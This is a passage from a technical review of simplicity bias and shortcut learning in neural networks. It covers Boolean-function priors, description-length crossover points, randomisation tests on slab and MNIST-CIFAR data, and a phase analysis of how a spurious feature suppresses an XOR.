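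Mingard and colleagues then used the untrained networks to predict the results of training. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity before training by this factor, calculated for the most accurate functions at that level. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions that SGD found in 1,000 training runs.

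A shortcut that always fits has ε = 0, so its advantage over the core rule stays as large as it was before training. If the shortcut is wrong on 5% of inputs, that advantage is multiplied by 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, after 100 examples. However, these predictions concern broad levels of complexity. Among 2^128 functions, x3 and x1x2 are both extremely simple, so a theory can correctly predict the level of complexity but be of little use in predicting which of the two a network will choose.

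### Why ignoring bits counts as simple

Functions that ignore most of their input are simple by nearly every measure. For example, a function of seven bits has 128 outputs, one for each possible input. If the function depends on only two of those bits, the full list of outputs compresses well, because it can be reconstructed from four outputs and the positions of the two bits. The function is equally simple whether or not the ignored bits are the core features.

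Sensitivity measures the same property more directly. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. A function that depends on m bits has a sensitivity of at most m at every input. The sensitivity is 1 everywhere for x3, 2 for x1x2, and N for parity, the product of all N bits. For functions with outputs of ±1, the average sensitivity over all inputs equals the average degree of the products in the Fourier–Walsh expansion, weighted by their squared coefficients.

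Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that Transformers with random parameters are biased towards low sensitivity. Attention averages information over all N input positions, so flipping one bit changes the average by only about 1/N. Layer normalisation can then magnify this small change, because it divides the activations at each position by their standard deviation. But the magnification is large only when the standard deviation is close to zero, which rarely happens with random parameters.

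The theorem concerns inputs at which no single flip changes the answer. With probability 1, a Transformer with width D and L layers has at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) such inputs once N is large enough. With a width of 257 and four layers, this is N^27. By comparison, a Boolean function chosen at random has at least one such input only about 63% of the time. The bias is therefore a property of Transformers, and not just a result of many functions having low sensitivity.

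A function without any such inputs, like parity, takes up zero volume in the parameter space at long input lengths. The same is true of x1x2, and even of x3, because flipping the one bit that matters always changes the answer, so the theorem gives no reason to expect x3 over x1x2. It also doesn't specify how long the inputs must be. In experiments with moderate lengths, Kövér and colleagues found that trained Transformers reliably learned to report the first bit and to take a majority vote, but failed at parity.

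### The cost of a rule and the cost of its errors

The second account uses description length. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs of a training set, and the sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits of information as possible. The sender first transmits a model, then whatever the receiver needs to correct the model's predictions. A label to which the model gives probability p takes −log2 p bits to send, so the sender needs almost no bits when the model is confident and correct, and many when it is confident and wrong.

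Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, suggest that neural networks behave approximately like a sender who minimises the total. Apart from the cost of unavoidable noise in the labels, which is the same for every model, the expected total is

total cost = L + N·d,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and d is the average number of excess bits per example. A shortcut has a small L and a larger d. A more accurate core rule has a larger L and a smaller d. The two totals are equal when

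L_shortcut + N·d_shortcut = L_core + N·d_core,

and solving for N gives the crossover point,

N* = (L_core − L_shortcut) / (d_shortcut − d_core).

If the core rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, N* is 2,000 / 0.1 = 20,000 examples. The total description is 1,000 bits shorter with the shortcut at 10,000 examples, and 1,000 bits shorter with the core rule at 30,000.

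The table below uses the same 2,000-bit gap and assumes the core rule is always right. A shortcut that is right with probability q then needs −q·log2 q − (1 − q)·log2(1 − q) excess bits per example.

| Shortcut is right on | Excess bits per example | Crossover N* | Exceptions among N* examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.286 | about 7,000 | about 350 |
| 98.7% | 0.100 | about 20,000 | about 260 |
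| 99.9% | 0.011 | about 175,000 | about 175 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | none |

The amount of data a model needs before it stops relying on a shortcut varies greatly, but the number of exceptions to the shortcut it needs varies much less. A huge dataset can therefore still contain too few examples in which the shortcut fails.

In the last row, neither rule has any excess cost, so the denominator of N* is zero. The shortcut's description remains 2,000 bits shorter than the core rule's however much data the learner sees, as with x3 in the three-bit example. A change that shortens the core rule's description can still help. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining does this, because a pretrained model already contains some of the structure the core rule needs.

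The description-length formula resembles the calculation by Mingard and colleagues. If a function's initial probability is 2^(−K) and its chance of fitting the data is (1 − ε)^m, the negative base-2 logarithm of the product is K + m·log2(1/(1 − ε)), which is again a fixed term plus an amount for each example. The two accounts treat exceptions differently. Mingard and colleagues consider networks that fit every training example, so a single exception rules out the pure shortcut. In the compression account, a learner can keep the shortcut and use extra bits to describe the exceptions.

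### Coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the formula on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to decide whether the digit was at least 5. The shape of the digit always gave the right answer, while its colour matched the label in 75% of the images. A rule based on colour therefore needs about 0.81 excess bits per image. Small networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

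To predict where the switch would occur, they measured the description length of each rule. They trained networks on larger and larger sets of data in which they had shuffled every feature except one. At each size, they counted how many more bits the network needed to encode the next labels than a fully trained network would, then added up these differences. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

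Across all the variants tested, the predicted and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks changed more gradually than the theory predicts, because the theory assumes the learner uses either colour or shape, while a real network can use some of each. The experiments used only small fully connected networks and simple images, because the method requires training a new network for each training-set size.

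More data can also make a model less reliable. In a second experiment, Marty and colleagues randomly flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. The images came from two equally common sources with opposite colour rules, so colour alone didn't predict the label. But each image also had one of 50 patterns specific to its source in its last column of pixels. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the source, apply the right colour rule and predict every label, including the flipped ones.

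This rule needs a long description but saves about 0.61 bits per image compared with using shape. The networks relied on shape when trained on moderate amounts of data and switched to the patterns and colours when trained on more. The switch improves accuracy on held-out images from the same sources, but the rule does not help on images from a new source with different patterns. Increasing the number of patterns delayed the switch, as the formula predicts.

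A learner may prefer the robust rule only within a limited range of training-set sizes. With less data it prefers the simple shortcut, and with more data the complex one. This range can be empty if, as data increases, the complex shortcut becomes preferable to the simple one before the robust rule does. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the amount of data can sometimes protect a model, but to use this in practice a designer would need to know which cues are unreliable and how complex they are.

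### Architecture or optimiser

Researchers disagree about whether simplicity bias comes from the network's architecture or from the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts its parameters. Valle Pérez and colleagues favour the architecture. They note that networks generalise well when trained by very different methods, including some that do not use gradients, and that replacing SGD with ordinary gradient descent changes accuracy by at most a few per cent. The close match between random sampling and SGD in experiments by Mingard and colleagues also supports this view.

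In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the role of the architecture by changing the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies. Each image combined a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset with a small photograph from CIFAR-10, and either half was enough to predict the label. A network with ReLU units relied entirely on the digits. When only the photographs were informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected by chance. They then searched for one activation function that favoured the photographs and another that favoured the digits, and each made the network rely more on the intended half.

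This shows that the optimiser alone does not determine the choice, but the network's reliance on each half still changed during training, and after long enough training it came to depend mainly on the simpler features. Teney and colleagues also had to use validation data in which only the desired half predicted the label, so the new activation functions contained information about which feature to use.

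The best argument that the optimiser causes the preference for simple functions is based on flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters barely increase the error, and there is evidence that SGD tends to find flat solutions, especially when each step uses few examples. The error bound by Lintilhac and Shaikh assumes a learner of this kind. To derive it, they constructed Transformers for Boolean functions and showed that the upper limit on their sharpness, the opposite of flatness, is lower for functions of lower degree. Trained Transformers had sharpness and parameter norms about a hundred times lower than the constructed ones. An optimiser that tends to find flat solutions could therefore favour low-degree functions, but the architecture determines which functions have flat solutions.

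The bias that the first camp attributes to architecture also depends on the initial weights. Mingard and colleagues changed the bias of a tanh network by changing only the size of its initial weights. There is good evidence that architecture and initial weights together can produce a general preference for simple functions. The evidence is much weaker that they determine which of two simple features a network learns, and the speed at which each feature grows during training may matter more there. Mingard and colleagues accept that SGD can add useful biases of its own, and think it probably does so in large language models.

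### When simplicity is the wrong preference

A preference for simple functions helps only when the intended function is simple. Teney and colleagues looked for better activation functions on more than 20 datasets. For standard image classification, they found almost no improvement over ReLU, and a search that started from ReLU ended close to GeLU, a widely used smooth variant.

The results changed when the network had to output the digit in the image as a number instead of choosing among ten classes. Learned activation functions then clearly outperformed ReLU, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions, as measured by how much a network's output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples. Learned activation functions also closed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees on 16 tabular datasets, where small differences in a date or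 category can matter a great deal. On 22 arithmetic and algorithmic tasks, a single activation function learned from all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

In a follow-up, *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the non-linear functions in both the attention and feed-forward layers of Transformers. The new designs learned four-digit addition two to three times faster than the standard one. However, designs tuned for one algorithmic task rarely helped on another, and many did worse than the standard Transformer. Simply strengthening or weakening the preference for simplicity therefore seems unlikely to suit every task.

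*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues against the usual preference for simple solutions when a problem is hard. If engineers have failed to solve a problem for decades, a very simple solution is probably a shortcut, even if it does well on held-out data. This is a sensible reason for suspicion, but some hard problems do have simple solutions, and there is no way to identify them in advance from this argument.

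### Do the measures agree?

x3 is at least as simple as x1x2 by all the measures of simplicity, but the measures rank other functions differently. The table compares four functions of N bits, where N is odd.

| Function | Degree | Average sensitivity | Inputs at which no single flip changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1 | 1 | none |
| Product of two bits | 2 | 2 | none |
| Majority of all bits | N | grows as √N | nearly all |
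| Product of all bits (parity) | N | N | none |

All four functions have short programs, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. Majority and parity are equally complex by degree, although majority has much less weight on its high-degree products. Their average sensitivities differ clearly, which fits the finding that Transformers learn majority but not parity. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that complexity measures agreed only partially on seven-bit functions, because the measures correlated but detected different regularities. The researchers left open which measure best describes real data.

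A measure of simplicity can also be circular if it defines the simple feature as the one the network uses, because "networks prefer simple features" is then true by definition. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that some earlier work measured simplicity bias by the difference in a model's accuracy on spurious and core features. Degree, sensitivity and compressed length avoid this circularity because they depend only on the function, so experiments that use them can contradict the claim that networks prefer simple functions.

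The description length used by Marty and colleagues lies somewhere in between. It measures how quickly a network learns each feature alone, so a preference for the lower-scoring feature when data are scarce is to be expected. Predicting the training set size at which the preference changes is a real test, and the prediction was accurate. But it required versions of the data with only one informative feature, which Marty and colleagues could produce because they had added the colours and patterns to the images themselves.

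## Experiments with several predictive features

An experimenter who knows where each predictive feature is in the input can test which ones a network uses by breaking the link between one feature and the label, leaving the others intact, and measuring how accuracy changes. Accuracy on ordinary held-out data does not reveal this. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, ran this test with artificial data and found that networks used only the simplest feature. Experiments on natural photographs have found a weaker effect, in which networks depend too much on some features but still use others.

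### The randomisation test

The randomisation test shuffles one set of coordinates across the test examples, so each example keeps its label and its other coordinates but gets its shuffled values from another example chosen at random. These values still look normal but carry no information about the label. If accuracy falls to chance, the model was using no other coordinates that predict the label. If accuracy stays the same, the model can do without the shuffled coordinates.

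In the three-bit example, shuffling x3 cuts the accuracy of the rule "answer x3" from 100% to 50% and leaves the accuracy of "answer x1·x2" at 100%. Shuffling x1 and x2 does the reverse.

Accuracy can miss a feature's weak influence on a model. Suppose a model computes 0.9·x3 + 0.1·x1x2 and answers with the sign. The sign always matches that of x3, so shuffling x1 and x2 does not affect accuracy, but it makes the output's magnitude vary between 0.8 and 1. Shah and colleagues therefore also compared the networks' raw outputs before and after the shuffle. Their main score was the AUC, which is 1 when every positive example gets a higher output than every negative one, and about 0.5 when the outputs are uninformative.

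### Linear and slab coordinates

Shah and colleagues built their inputs mainly from two kinds of coordinate. A linear coordinate lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a threshold at zero separates them. A slab coordinate has bands that alternate between the classes. In a 3-slab coordinate, one class occupies the middle band and the other occupies the two outer bands, so separating them takes two thresholds. Shah and colleagues measured a coordinate's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that coordinate alone. A linear coordinate needs 1 piece, a 5-slab needs 4 and a 7-slab needs 6.

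The main dataset had one linear coordinate and forty-nine 5-slabs, each enough to determine the label on its own. A second dataset had one 5-slab and forty-nine 7-slabs. In both, a random rotation mixed the coordinates before the network received them, so no input corresponded to a single feature.

Each image in a third dataset joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with a car, and the other paired 1 with a truck. Shah and colleagues trained four standard convolutional networks on 50,000 of these images.

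| Training data | Simplest feature | AUC, simplest feature shuffled | AUC, all other features shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 linear, 49 5-slabs | linear | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 linear, 249 5-slabs | linear | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 5-slab, 49 7-slabs | 5-slab | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 1 5-slab, 249 7-slabs | 5-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit joined to photograph | digit | 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.00 |

Shuffling all the complex features also left the raw outputs essentially unchanged, so those features had almost no influence. The networks ignored the 5-slab when a linear coordinate was available, but used only the 5-slab when the alternatives were 7-slabs. Whether they used a feature therefore depended on how simple it was compared with the others. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and changing the optimiser or the activation function made no difference.

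The networks could learn the complex features. They reached 100% accuracy using the slabs when the linear coordinate was removed. GoogLeNet, one of the four image networks, reached 95.4% on the photographs alone. But once a network can recognize the digits, it gets every training image right, so learning about cars and trucks cannot improve its training accuracy.

A classifier that averages over all d coordinates can be harder to fool, because an attacker has to change many coordinates at once. Its margin (the distance from an example to the decision boundary) grows with √d. The trained networks lacked this protection. Shah and colleagues found that adding the same small perturbation to every input ruined the networks' accuracy, and 99.6% of that perturbation fell on the linear coordinate.

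### A less reliable simple feature

Simplicity bias might be harmless if networks gave up a simple feature whenever a better one was available. Shah and colleagues tested whether they do by making the linear coordinate unreliable. For 10% of examples, they drew it from the narrow gap between the classes, where it carried no information, so the best threshold on it was right 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 coordinates was a 7-slab that predicted the label perfectly.

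Six fully connected networks of different sizes, each trained on 40,000 examples with the best settings found in a wide search, reached test accuracies between 94.0% and 94.9%. Shuffling all the slabs left accuracy at about that level, but shuffling the linear coordinate reduced it to 50%. The same kinds of network reached 100% when the data didn't include the linear coordinate, so adding a simple but noisy feature lowered their accuracy.

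The networks classified 98.4% to 99.9% of the training data correctly. The best threshold on the linear coordinate misclassifies about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples, so the networks must have memorised most of these exceptions. This may explain why they differed from the networks of Qiu and colleagues, which saw a steady supply of fresh examples and eventually learned the core function.

Two standard remedies also failed. One was to average the outputs of several separately trained networks. On a noisier version of the data, where the linear coordinate was right 75% of the time, a single network and an average of ten both scored 75%, because all ten used the same coordinate and made the same mistakes. But when every coordinate was a 5-slab, the networks relied on different coordinates, and averaging ten of them raised accuracy by about 20 points.

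The other remedy was adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to fool it. The data had twenty coordinates: ten 5-slabs with narrow gaps between the bands and ten 7-slabs with wide gaps. A classifier using only the 5-slabs could withstand perturbations of size 0.30, and one using all twenty coordinates could withstand 0.62. The networks became robust to perturbations of up to 0.25 by combining the 5-slabs. When trained with perturbations of 0.30 or more, they did no better than chance, and they never started using the 7-slabs.

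Changing the starting weights was more effective. A network that had learned to use 7-slabs before the linear coordinate was added kept using them along with the new coordinate. Starting halfway between those weights and random ones greatly reduced this effect.

### What the theorem proves

Shah and colleagues also proved, for a simplified case, that a network will neglect a slab coordinate. The first coordinate, x1, equals the label. The second, x2, is 0 when the label is −1, and is +1 or −1 at random when the label is +1. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are noise. The network has one hidden layer of k ReLU units. Its output weights are fixed at +1/√k or −1/√k, so training changes only the weights going into the hidden units.

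After a fixed number of training steps, with high probability, every hidden unit has

weight on x1 ≈ 2/√k in size, and weight on x2 of order at most 1/√(dk·log d).

The weight on the linear coordinate is larger than the slab weights by a factor of at least about √d, and the slab weights have hardly moved from their small random starting values. The test error shrinks towards zero as d grows.

The two coordinates differ because only x1 is linearly correlated with the label. The average of x2 is zero in both classes, so training pushes a small weight on it almost equally in both directions.

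The linear weight stops at 2/√k because the loss reaches zero there. When the label is +1, about half of the k units are active, and each adds (1/√k)·(2/√k) = 2/k to the output, for a total of about 1. The theorem uses the hinge loss, which is zero once the output reaches 1 on the correct side, so the weights stop changing before the network has learned anything about x2.

The theorem does not cover longer training, deeper networks or the more common cross-entropy loss, which never reaches exactly zero. It also assumes that each step uses a fresh batch of examples and that the number of examples grows at least as fast as d².

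### Predictivity and availability

The number of linear pieces does not always explain which feature a network relies on. Hermann and colleagues gave networks two features that were equally simple by that measure, and the networks still relied more on one of them.

Each feature was a number whose sign matched the label with a chosen probability, called its predictivity. To control the feature's availability, Hermann and colleagues multiplied it by an amplification factor, then embedded it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input. Amplifying a feature makes it account for more of the variation in the input but doesn't make it a better predictor of the label.

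Even the statistically best classifier would use both features to some extent, so a measure called shortcut bias captures a network's excess reliance on the shortcut. It equals how much more closely the network's answers follow the shortcut than the core feature across a grid of 900 combinations, minus the same quantity for the best classifier. Shortcut bias lies between −1 and 1.

When two features were each right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the one that was more amplified. With enough amplification, they relied more on a feature even when it was less predictive than the other. The shortcut bias was 0.53 in one example, and deeper networks were more biased.

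The bias depended on nonlinearity. Networks with linear units were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a clear bias. Hermann and colleagues supported this with an analysis of very wide two-layer networks, using an approximation known as the neural tangent kernel. In the linear case, neither feature gets an advantage from amplification. In the ReLU case, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

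a·μ,

where a is the amplification and μ is the average distance of the feature from zero within each class, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. By this formula, the weaker feature wins if its amplification is more than about 1.24 times as large. A feature that is right only 60% of the time would need about five times the amplification.

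This result predicts which feature the network relies on more, but gives little indication of how much more. The network's sensitivities to the two features are identical in the first eight derivatives that the analysis compares and differ only in the ninth. The derivation also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes little variation within each class.

In images, enlarging a feature can have the same effect as amplifying it. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on pictures of a circle and a square in which each shape's colour predicted the label. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable cue. In photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network more accurate on birds in the wrong habitat. Backgrounds may therefore become shortcuts partly because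 they cover so many pixels.

### Equally predictive cues

Amplification and a count of linear pieces may both miss some differences between colour, shape and size. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared such cues directly. In training, each of three classes had its own colour, shape, size and orientation, so any one of the four cues was enough to identify the class. The test images combined cues from different classes, so the network's answer showed which cue it followed.

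All three types of network tested relied most heavily on colour. A fully connected network and a vision transformer (a Transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches) followed colour almost 100% of the time. A convolutional network also picked up size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking was stable across ten random starting points, and when colour was not available, the networks relied on size instead.

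Scimeca and colleagues measured each cue's complexity by finding the smallest version of the convolutional network that could learn it with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even the largest version, with 273,000 parameters, could not learn orientation to that level. This order matches the order of preference. But like the description length used by Marty and colleagues, the measure depends on how easily a network learns the cue.

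Their test also gives weaker evidence of neglect than the randomisation test does. If one cue determines every answer, agreement with each of the other cues must fall to one third, whether the network ignores those cues or gives them too little weight to change the answer.

The results were less extreme on photographs of faces. When ethnicity, gender and age were equally predictive, networks tended to use ethnicity most and age least, but no cue dominated. The three cues together did not fully account for the networks' accuracy, so the faces probably contained another, unlabelled cue. Scimeca and colleagues rightly warn that a network may rely on a socially harmful cue simply because it is easy to learn.

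### Confidence with 95% of the pixels masked

Some predictive features in real images are meaningless to people. For *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) took networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and masked each image one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence. They stopped when 5% of the pixels were left, about 51 out of 1,024.

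| Network | Full images | Chosen 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | New network trained and tested on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 53.7% |

The networks were slightly more confident on the chosen pixels than on the full images. People who saw the same kind of masked image were right only 19.2% of the time.

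The search used the network itself to choose the pixels, and it covered so many subsets that it could find one that triggers the network's original answer even if the network normally uses much more of the image. The chosen pixels were also specific to one network. One ResNet18 classified a set of them with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet18 trained in the same way reached only 25.8% on the same set.

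Carter and colleagues argue that the patterns are real nonetheless, because new networks trained only on the chosen pixels did almost as well on test images as the original networks. But the original network had also chosen the pixels in the test images, so their positions could have encoded its predictions. The last column of the table avoids this problem by using pixels chosen at random. These still allowed about 50% accuracy, five times the chance rate, so sparse patterns carry a good deal of information about the label.

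The experiment shows that a few pixels can be enough for a confident answer, but not that the network ignores the rest. More encouragingly, a model that averaged several networks needed more pixels to reach the same confidence, presumably because the networks relied on different patterns, as they did in the all-5-slab data.

### Newer models and natural images

Synthetic experiments have also found that networks completely ignore some predictive features. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) repeated the digit-and-photograph experiment with a four-layer network. Replacing each digit with one from the other class produced nearly 100% error, while swapping cars and trucks had no effect. Muon, a recent optimiser that gives weaker features a larger share of each update, did not help. When Yunis repeatedly blocked the strongest directions in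 the weights and retrained the network, it eventually came to rely on the photographs. Larger networks trained this way did not clearly outperform ordinary ones.

The effect also occurs in newer architectures. In *Sometimes less is more* (2026), Transformers had such an extreme simplicity bias on Boolean functions that researchers could construct datasets on which the models failed to learn from noisy data. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) compared networks on images with artificial shortcuts and found that vision transformers relied on the shortcuts most and convolutional networks least. This agrees with the difference Scimeca and colleagues found.

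On natural images, networks do not generally ignore a predictive feature completely. The best evidence comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), in which Burgert, Stoll and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They smoothed away texture, or disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A coarse grid disrupts an object's overall shape, and a fine one also disrupts its parts.

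| | Texture smoothed | Coarse shuffle | Fine shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet50, modern training | – | – | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | – | – | 65% |
| People | – | – | 76% |

A network that used texture alone could have kept 80% of its accuracy after a large loss of texture only if the remaining texture was enough. That is a real possibility, because Burgert and colleagues found that this kind of smoothing left about half the texture in place. They also selected mostly images that a ResNet50 had classified with high confidence, which probably contain several strong cues, so losing any one cue would matter less. Still, the networks clearly responded to more than one cue, and better training made them less dependent on local shape.

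These results challenge an earlier finding that convolutional networks classify by texture. That finding came from a cue-conflict test, which gives an object of one class the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Burgert and colleagues object that the texture also covers the background, which gives it an advantage, and that it carries colour and pieces of shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that the test showed no clear preference in OpenCLIP, a newer family of models trained on images paired with text. A revised test showed a preference for shape, but sensitivity to shape and sensitivity to texture both contributed to accuracy.

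Other measurements of large pretrained models also show that they favor some features without ignoring others. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* compared how strongly CLIP models respond to coarse and fine detail. The ratio of coarse to fine was 3.2 for a vision transformer and 1.6 for a ResNet-50.

Pretraining can also change which feature a network relies on when natural images contain a planted shortcut. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on photographs of dogs and cats learned to depend on a planted shortcut. It depended more on the animals when it was first trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes many dogs and cats. This is consistent with the experiment in which Shah and colleagues started from a network that already used 7-slabs. Results from networks trained from scratch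 may therefore overstate how readily a pretrained model will adopt a new shortcut, at least when pretraining has covered the core feature.

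## How training lets the easier feature suppress the harder one

Measures of simplicity do not predict which of two simple features a network will use. This depends partly on how fast the network learns each feature, because learning the faster one can slow the learning of the other. Once the faster feature gives the right answer on most examples, those examples have little further effect on the weights, so the network loses most of the gradient it needs to learn the harder feature.

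The loss function causes this effect. With the logistic loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no labels, the strength of an example's push on the weights depends on m, the network's output multiplied by the label:

push = 1/(1 + e^m).

A positive m means the network is right. The push is 0.5 at m = 0, where an untrained network starts, about 0.05 at m = 3, and about 0.95 at m = −3. Unlike the push from the hinge loss in the theorem by Shah and colleagues, this push never reaches zero, so a suppressed feature can still grow, though slowly.

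### An XOR with a shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar followed this process mathematically through a whole training run in their XOR model. Of the d input bits, x1 and x2 determine the label, −x1x2, while x3 matches it except on a share λ of the examples, and the rest are noise. (λ is the share of exceptions throughout this section.)

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, each with incoming weights w and an output weight a. Four units are enough to compute the XOR exactly, because

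−x1x2 = ½(|x1 − x2| − |x1 + x2|),

and two ReLU units can add up to an absolute value. A unit therefore contributes to the XOR through its weight along x1 − x2 if a is positive, or along x1 + x2 if a is negative. To contribute to the shortcut, it only needs a weight on x3 with the same sign as a.

Each unit starts with random incoming weights of typical size θ/√d and an output weight of +θ or −θ, where θ is small. Stochastic gradient descent then trains both layers, using a fresh batch of examples at every step.

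In the first and shortest phase, each unit's weight on x3 takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. Because x3 predicts the label on its own, each step moves the weight towards that sign by about η·θ·(½ − λ), where η is the learning rate, regardless of the weight's current size. The weight starts at about θ/√d in size, so if it has the wrong sign, it crosses zero after roughly 1/(η√d) steps.

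In the second phase, the weight on x3 grows exponentially. A unit's output weight grows along with it, which strengthens the push at every step. If w_sp is the weight on x3 and w_sig is the weight on the XOR, then, leaving out constants and powers of log d,

growth of w_sp per step ≈ η(|w_sp| + θ),

growth of w_sig per step is at most η(|w_sig| + θ/√d).

Both weights grow in proportion to their own size, but the fixed term that starts the growth is √d times smaller for the XOR than for the shortcut, or 100 times smaller with 10,000 bits. The XOR's term is small because neither x1 nor x2 alone predicts the label. The average gradient would not move a linear unit towards the XOR, and it moves a ReLU unit that way only through examples on which x1 and x2 determine whether the unit is active. Such examples are rare while the XOR weights are tiny.

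By the end of this phase, the network's output matches x3 on nearly every input. The XOR is far behind, but nothing has slowed its growth yet.

Suppression begins in the third phase, which takes up most of the run. The spurious weights are so large that m is close to some value γ on typical majority examples and close to −γ on typical minority ones. The push from each majority example shrinks to about e^(−γ), and the growth of the XOR weight shrinks with it. The growth of the weight on x3 also slows but doesn't stop, so the suppression gets stronger. Over the whole phase, the XOR weight increases by no more than a power of log d.

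### The theorem and its condition

Suppose λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of bits grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C) for some large constant C, the network ends the run with

majority accuracy ≥ 1 − d^(−C), and minority accuracy ≤ d^(−C).

As d grows, these accuracies approach 100% and 0%. The run lasts about log(d)/η steps, or slightly fewer for larger starting weights. An earlier proof showed that a network of this kind can learn the XOR in about the same number of steps if x3 is uninformative, so the failure comes from the shortcut and not from the difficulty of the XOR.

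The condition on λ comes from the third phase. The weight on x3 keeps growing only while the majority examples push it up more than the minority examples push it down, which requires e^(−γ) to be larger than λ. By the end of the run, γ is about log log d, so e^(−γ) is about 1/log d. The first two phases also occur without this condition, when λ is a constant below ½.

The theorem covers two-layer networks trained with large batches on binary inputs that have one core and one spurious feature. It describes the network after a certain length of training, so it does not show that the XOR stays suppressed forever.

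### When a fixed share of examples are exceptions

If λ stays constant as d grows, the minority examples eventually stop the growth of the shortcut. The pushes on x3 balance when

(1 − λ)·1/(1 + e^γ) = λ·1/(1 + e^(−γ)),

which gives γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ). At this point each majority example pushes with strength λ and each minority example with strength 1 − λ. Multiplying by the size of each group gives λ(1 − λ) for both. These pushes cancel for x3, because the two groups push its weight in opposite directions. For the XOR, which is right in both groups, they add up to 2λ(1 − λ).

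LaBonte and Muthukumar used this balance to estimate when the XOR overtakes the shortcut. They considered a single idealised unit whose spurious weight is already at its equilibrium value, √γ*, and whose XOR weight starts at a small value w0. The XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ)γ*, where the factor γ* is the square of the unit's output weight. It reaches the size of the spurious weight at

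τ* = log(√γ*/w0) / R(λ).

Time here is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. For w0 = 0.01, the formula gives:

| Share of exceptions λ | γ* | R(λ) | Crossing time τ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.195 | 21.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.444 | 10.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.395 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 59.0 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.014 | 404 |

At a learning rate of 0.05, a crossing time of 12.6 is about 250 steps and one of 59 is about 1,200 steps. This count starts after the spurious weight reaches equilibrium, which takes additional steps. When exceptions are rare, making them ten times rarer multiplies the delay by roughly five to seven.

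The first row of the table suggests that the formula is plausible only for fairly strong shortcuts. Weakening the shortcut from λ = 0.2 to λ = 0.4 should not make the XOR harder to learn, but the crossing time doubles because the idealisation ties the unit's output weight to its spurious weight, so a unit with almost no shortcut can hardly learn anything.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved the formula for the idealised equations. Their proof ignores how the growing XOR weight affects the pushes, an effect they argue changes the crossing time only by a constant. They did not prove that a real network follows these equations, but supported that claim with simulations, mostly with 100 bits and 10 hidden units. With large enough λ, the spurious weights rose and then fell, several units began to learn the XOR around step 500, and the networks eventually classified both groups perfectly. However, different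 units ended up with the two features, so the simulations don't match the account in which the XOR overtakes the shortcut within one unit.

### How complexity and correlation affect the delay

Qiu and colleagues had already found the same slowdown in a more general setting. They showed that a part of the network that has learned only the spurious feature does best with outputs of size log((1 − λ)/λ), the same value as γ*. If the rest of the network still outputs almost nothing, the gradient for the core feature is

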